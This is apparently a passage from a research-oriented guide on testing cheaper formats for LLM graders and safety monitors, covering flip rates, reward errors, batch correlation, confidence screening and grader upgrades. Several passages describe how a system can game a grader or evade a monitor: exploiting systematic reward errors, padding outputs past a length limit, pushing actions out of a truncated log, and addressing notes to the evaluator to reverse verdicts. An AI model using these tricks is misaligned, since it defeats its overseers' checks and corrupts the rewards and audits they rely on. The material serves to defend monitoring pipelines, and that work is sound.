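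Whether a 10% flip rate is acceptable depends on how the pipeline uses the verdicts. In a benchmark average, flips in opposite directions cancel, so the 100 flips in the example lower the score by only 3 points. If every system loses the same 3 points, their ranking doesn't change. But suppose system P scores 62% and Q scores 60%. If the cheaper format lowers P by 4 points and Q by 1, perhaps because P's answers are longer and lose more to truncation, Q comes out ahead. A builder who compares systems should run the test on each system's output.

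Some evaluations correct the average score for the grader's known error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula θ = (q − α)/(s − α), where θ is the true share of correct answers, q is the share of all answers that the grader passes, s is the share of correct answers it passes, and α is the share of wrong answers it passes. If s is 0.9, α is 0.2 and the grader passes 69% of all answers, the estimate of θ is 70%.

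The correction works only for the format in which the builder measured s and α. Suppose a cheaper format makes the grader pass 30% of wrong answers instead of 20%, so that it passes 72% of answers overall. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 74%, although the system has not improved.

When verdicts serve as training rewards, the kind of error can matter more than the flip rate. If a grader passes a random share α of wrong answers and fails a random share β of correct ones, the average reward is 1 − β for a correct answer and α for a wrong one. The gap between them is J = 1 − α − β, which *Rate or Fate* (2026) uses to describe how far a reward checker is from guessing. Random errors shrink this gap, which slows learning, but correct answers still earn more on average as long as J is positive.

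A model in training can learn to exploit a systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false passes caused outcomes ranging from a poor plateau to collapse, while random ones did not. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate. But not every systematic error can be exploited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes faulty program tests that inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems. It also describes a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

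By this reasoning, verdicts that vary with the random order of a batch mostly add noise, because the model being graded can't control the order. A length limit is more dangerous, since that model can learn to write outputs long enough that their weakest passage falls outside the part the grader receives.

The grader's strength matters as well. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, using either real program tests or a language-model grader for the reward. The best score on the real tests was 0.900 when those tests supplied the reward, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the small grader, the training reward kept rising while the real score fell. Both graders accepted over 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the small one accepted were wrong. Each grader was used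 in only one run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

*Checking the Checkers* cites another experiment in which training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures won't hold for every task, but they suggest that a format that lowers a grader's accuracy by ten points could make useful training harmful.

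An alarm for rare, serious acts is the hardest case, because an overall flip rate is almost useless for judging it. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 actions, of which 20 are serious. In the reference format, it catches 18 of the serious actions and also flags 500 harmless ones. In the cheaper format, it flags the same 500 but catches only 12 of those 18. The flip rate is only 0.006%, but the number of missed serious actions rises from two to eight.

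A random sample of 1,000 of these actions would usually contain no serious acts, so the test has to rely on constructed ones. If a monitor using the format catches all n of them, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 5% of serious acts therefore takes 60 examples with no misses, and showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 300. The result still holds only for acts that resemble the examples.

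### Errors shared across a batch

Items graded in the same call can share an error, which weakens the evidence from a test. A thousand items in batches of 25 take only 40 calls. If the flips of two items in the same batch have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured flip rate grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the batch size. With batches of 25, even a correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the variance and raises the standard error in the example from about 1 point to 1.4. Xie and Alanwar account for this by resampling whole batches when they calculate their intervals.

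Shared errors are more serious for an alarm. Suppose an agent steals data in five steps, each of which should trigger an alarm on its own, and the monitor misses 20% of such steps. If it judged the steps independently, it would miss all five in about one theft in 3,000. If one call covers all five steps and the errors are completely shared, it misses the whole theft one time in five. Real monitors fall between these two rates, because the same model also tends to repeat its mistakes in separate calls.

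However, five steps that look harmless alone may reveal a plan when the monitor reads them together, and separate calls would hide it. A pipeline can grade each step alone and then give the monitor the whole sequence in another call. Batching unrelated actions from different agents saves money but doesn't help the monitor spot such a plan.

### When the system under review controls the presentation

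A flip rate from ordinary items measures how often the format changes the verdict when nobody has chosen the presentation to win a particular one. An AI system trained against a grader, or trying to avoid a monitor, may choose its presentation for that purpose. If each way of presenting a piece of bad work has an independent 5% chance of passing, a system that can try 20 of them gets at least one pass about 64% of the time.

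The simplest way to try to change a grader's verdict is to address the grader in the text it evaluates. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested this by adding a note to the evaluator at the end of the worse of two answers. Among 14 decision models of the same kind as JEV, the note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five models and 16.7% to 49.0% for the other nine. For Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, it reversed 0.4% to 2.3%.

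Accuracy on ordinary items did not predict which models were vulnerable. On five benchmarks, Mercury-Decide was statistically level with GPT-5.6 run without reasoning, yet Mercury-Decide was the most vulnerable of the 14 models. Having the models check each answer separately against a list of questions reduced the problem for all but one of the vulnerable models.

It is safest for the pipeline to build the evidence itself rather than rely on the agent's summary. It can record the agent's actions directly, choose screenshots by a fixed rule and keep them in chronological order. The agent still controls some of what the record contains. For example, if the pipeline keeps only the last 20,000 tokens of a log, an agent can push an earlier action out of the record by printing a long file. Selecting recorded actions instead of the end of the log would prevent this particular trick.

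To test for this, a builder can have the system present the failed item in each matched pair as favorably as it can. If the grader passes many more of these items in the cheaper format than in the reference format, the cheaper format is unsuitable for that system, even if the format's ordinary flip rate is low.

### Four pipeline designs

After the test, a builder can still choose how much to rely on the cheaper format. In this table, grading an item with full evidence costs 1 and using the cheaper format costs f. The example assumes that f is 0.2:

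| Design | Cost per item | Example | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence for every item | 1 | 1.00 | Those the grader makes even with full evidence |
| Cheap screening, then full review of a share e | f + e | 0.50 with e = 0.3 | Confident errors in the accepted items |
| Cheap format, with random audits of a share a | f + a | 0.25 with a = 0.05 | Most individual errors outside the audited sample |
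| Two cheap formats, with full review of the share d where they disagree | 2f + d | 0.50 with d = 0.1 | Errors that both formats share |

If people do the reviews or audits, e, a and d cost far more than the table suggests.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents comes close to the first design. In standard deployments, it receives the full conversation history, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, according to IT Brief Australia. People see only the interactions that look problematic. There seems to be no published test of how a shorter record would change the monitor's verdicts.

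Random audits are the most reliable way to estimate how often the cheaper format is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines model verdicts with human checks of randomly chosen items. In its simulations, the estimates remained valid even when every grader failed on the same items, about 8% of the total, because validity depended on the random audits. Better graders only reduced the number of human labels needed.

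The audits have to include items the grader seems sure about because, as Choi and colleagues point out, checking mainly low-confidence answers under-represents confident errors. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to an exam-style benchmark by confidence and sampled at random within each group. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when each group was sampled in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels. The standard-error formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for a plain random sample, so sampling by confidence group can be less accurate than plain random sampling if groups of different sizes get equal numbers of labels.

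A grader doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels this takes. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. Only six of the 56 pairings of a grader with an answering model saved labels, even under favorable assumptions.

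Audits are much worse at catching individual acts. If the cheaper monitor misses eight serious acts among 100,000 actions, auditing a random 1% of the actions has only about an 8% chance of finding any of them.

Reviewing disagreements between two formats finds only the errors they don't share. Suppose the grader is wrong on 20% of pass-or-fail items with each format, and on 15% with both. The verdicts then differ on 10% of items, and a perfect review of those raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. The review misses the errors on the other 15% because the two verdicts match.

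Shared errors are common even between different models. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the wrong rubric verdicts in which the decision model Jev was most confident. Three language models repeated 96.0% of these errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if mistakes were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing uncertain verdicts to these language models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

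Calling the same grader repeatedly helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over several calls to the same model. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one call to 48.2% with five. Errors across repeated Qwen3 calls were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes added almost no information.

### Whether confidence finds the errors

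Screening with a cheaper grader depends on that grader being less confident when it is wrong. A builder can test this on the labeled sample by sending the least confident share e of items to full review, then comparing the overall accuracy with that from sending the same number chosen at random. If the cheaper grader has accuracy A₁ and full review has accuracy A₂, random selection should give about (1 − e)A₁ + eA₂, and confidence is useful for choosing items only if it gives higher accuracy than random selection.

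In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, two decision models scored about 87% alone on a set of instruction-following comparisons, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.7%. Sending Opus 10% of the items, chosen by confidence, raised the score to 90.7%, while a random 10% would be expected to raise it to less than 88%. On harder questions, the system had to send 60% of the items to Opus and still scored two points below Opus.

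*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports a clear failure with an open decision model that was close to guessing on most benchmarks. To keep 97% of the stronger grader's accuracy, the system had to send that grader 92% to 100% of the items. Choosing which items to send by confidence gave about the same accuracy as choosing at random (85.4% versus 84.8% on one benchmark, and 74.1% versus 74.9% on another).

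After a correction, this model's confidence was fairly well calibrated, so when it reported 60%, it was right about 60% of the time. That didn't help identify its wrong verdicts, because a grader that guesses on every item can be calibrated by reporting its average accuracy each time. A builder should therefore measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, as well as whether it is calibrated.

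Confidence scores can help identify a grader's errors, but some errors are made with high confidence. Li and colleagues, whose system sends JEV's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra, found that JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors on pairwise comparisons. On long prose without a reference, every language model they tested was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance. Confident verdicts can also change in a new batch, so confidence measured in one format may not hold in another.

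The threshold also needs to be chosen using local data. Li and colleagues found that picking the threshold that did best on about 100 labeled items carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious rule, based on the lower end of the confidence interval, cut that risk to about 5%. In a live test of this rule on two new kinds of work, the system sent 74% of the items to GPT-6 Astra and matched its accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

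*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found in simulations that a grader's higher confidence became a less reliable sign of agreement with people as the number of candidate answers grew. With 20 candidates, the grader's confidence no longer reliably indicated whether its first choice was right, but it still indicated whether the best answer was among its top three.

For most pipelines, I would combine low-cost screening with random audits of the accepted items. Screening directs review to the items that look doubtful, and the audits show how many errors it misses.

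### Replacing the grader

All these measurements apply to one version of one grader. Yang and colleagues used four sets of judgments to compare smaller with larger Qwen3 models and older with newer MiniMax releases. Of 18 upgrades, only two clearly improved accuracy, and both were from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. None of the nine MiniMax upgrades made a clear difference. These tests compare only accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual verdicts change. Better models were less sensitive to answer order, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was swapped.

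Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how changing a grader's version affects individual decisions. They had old and new versions of three open-weight graders score the same research proposals, then selected the top 30%. The new version changed 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. These changes were 12, 35 and 14 percentage points larger, respectively, than those from rerunning the same version.

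The new Qwen grader was more lenient than the old one throughout, while the new Gemma grader was harsher on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones. The new Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of its scores but had no effect on the older Mistral version. A format that didn't distort the old grader's scores can therefore distort the new one's, so a builder has to repeat the format test after upgrading the grader.

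Zhang and Yang propose a smaller check to run first, with about 200 calls on a fixed set of varied items:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| More than half the scores are identical, or good and bad items barely differ | Don't use the new grader |
| The ranking changes more than it does when either version is rerun | Rescore the old items or keep the old grader |
| The ranking holds, but over 10% of decisions at the pass mark change | Adjust the scores to the new scale |

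The researchers set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the thresholds are a starting point. When they applied the check to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of decisions at the pass mark changed on the 48 test items. This revealed the problem but greatly understated its size, since 33% of decisions changed on the larger set of proposals. Adjusting the scores reduced that to 19%.

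Providers can also change a hosted model without a planned upgrade. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that moving to a newer version in the same family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. It recommends fixing the model version where possible and regularly rescoring the same set of items. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts in the study. One model version became unavailable partway through, so a builder who wants to compare an old grader with its replacement should do so while both are available.
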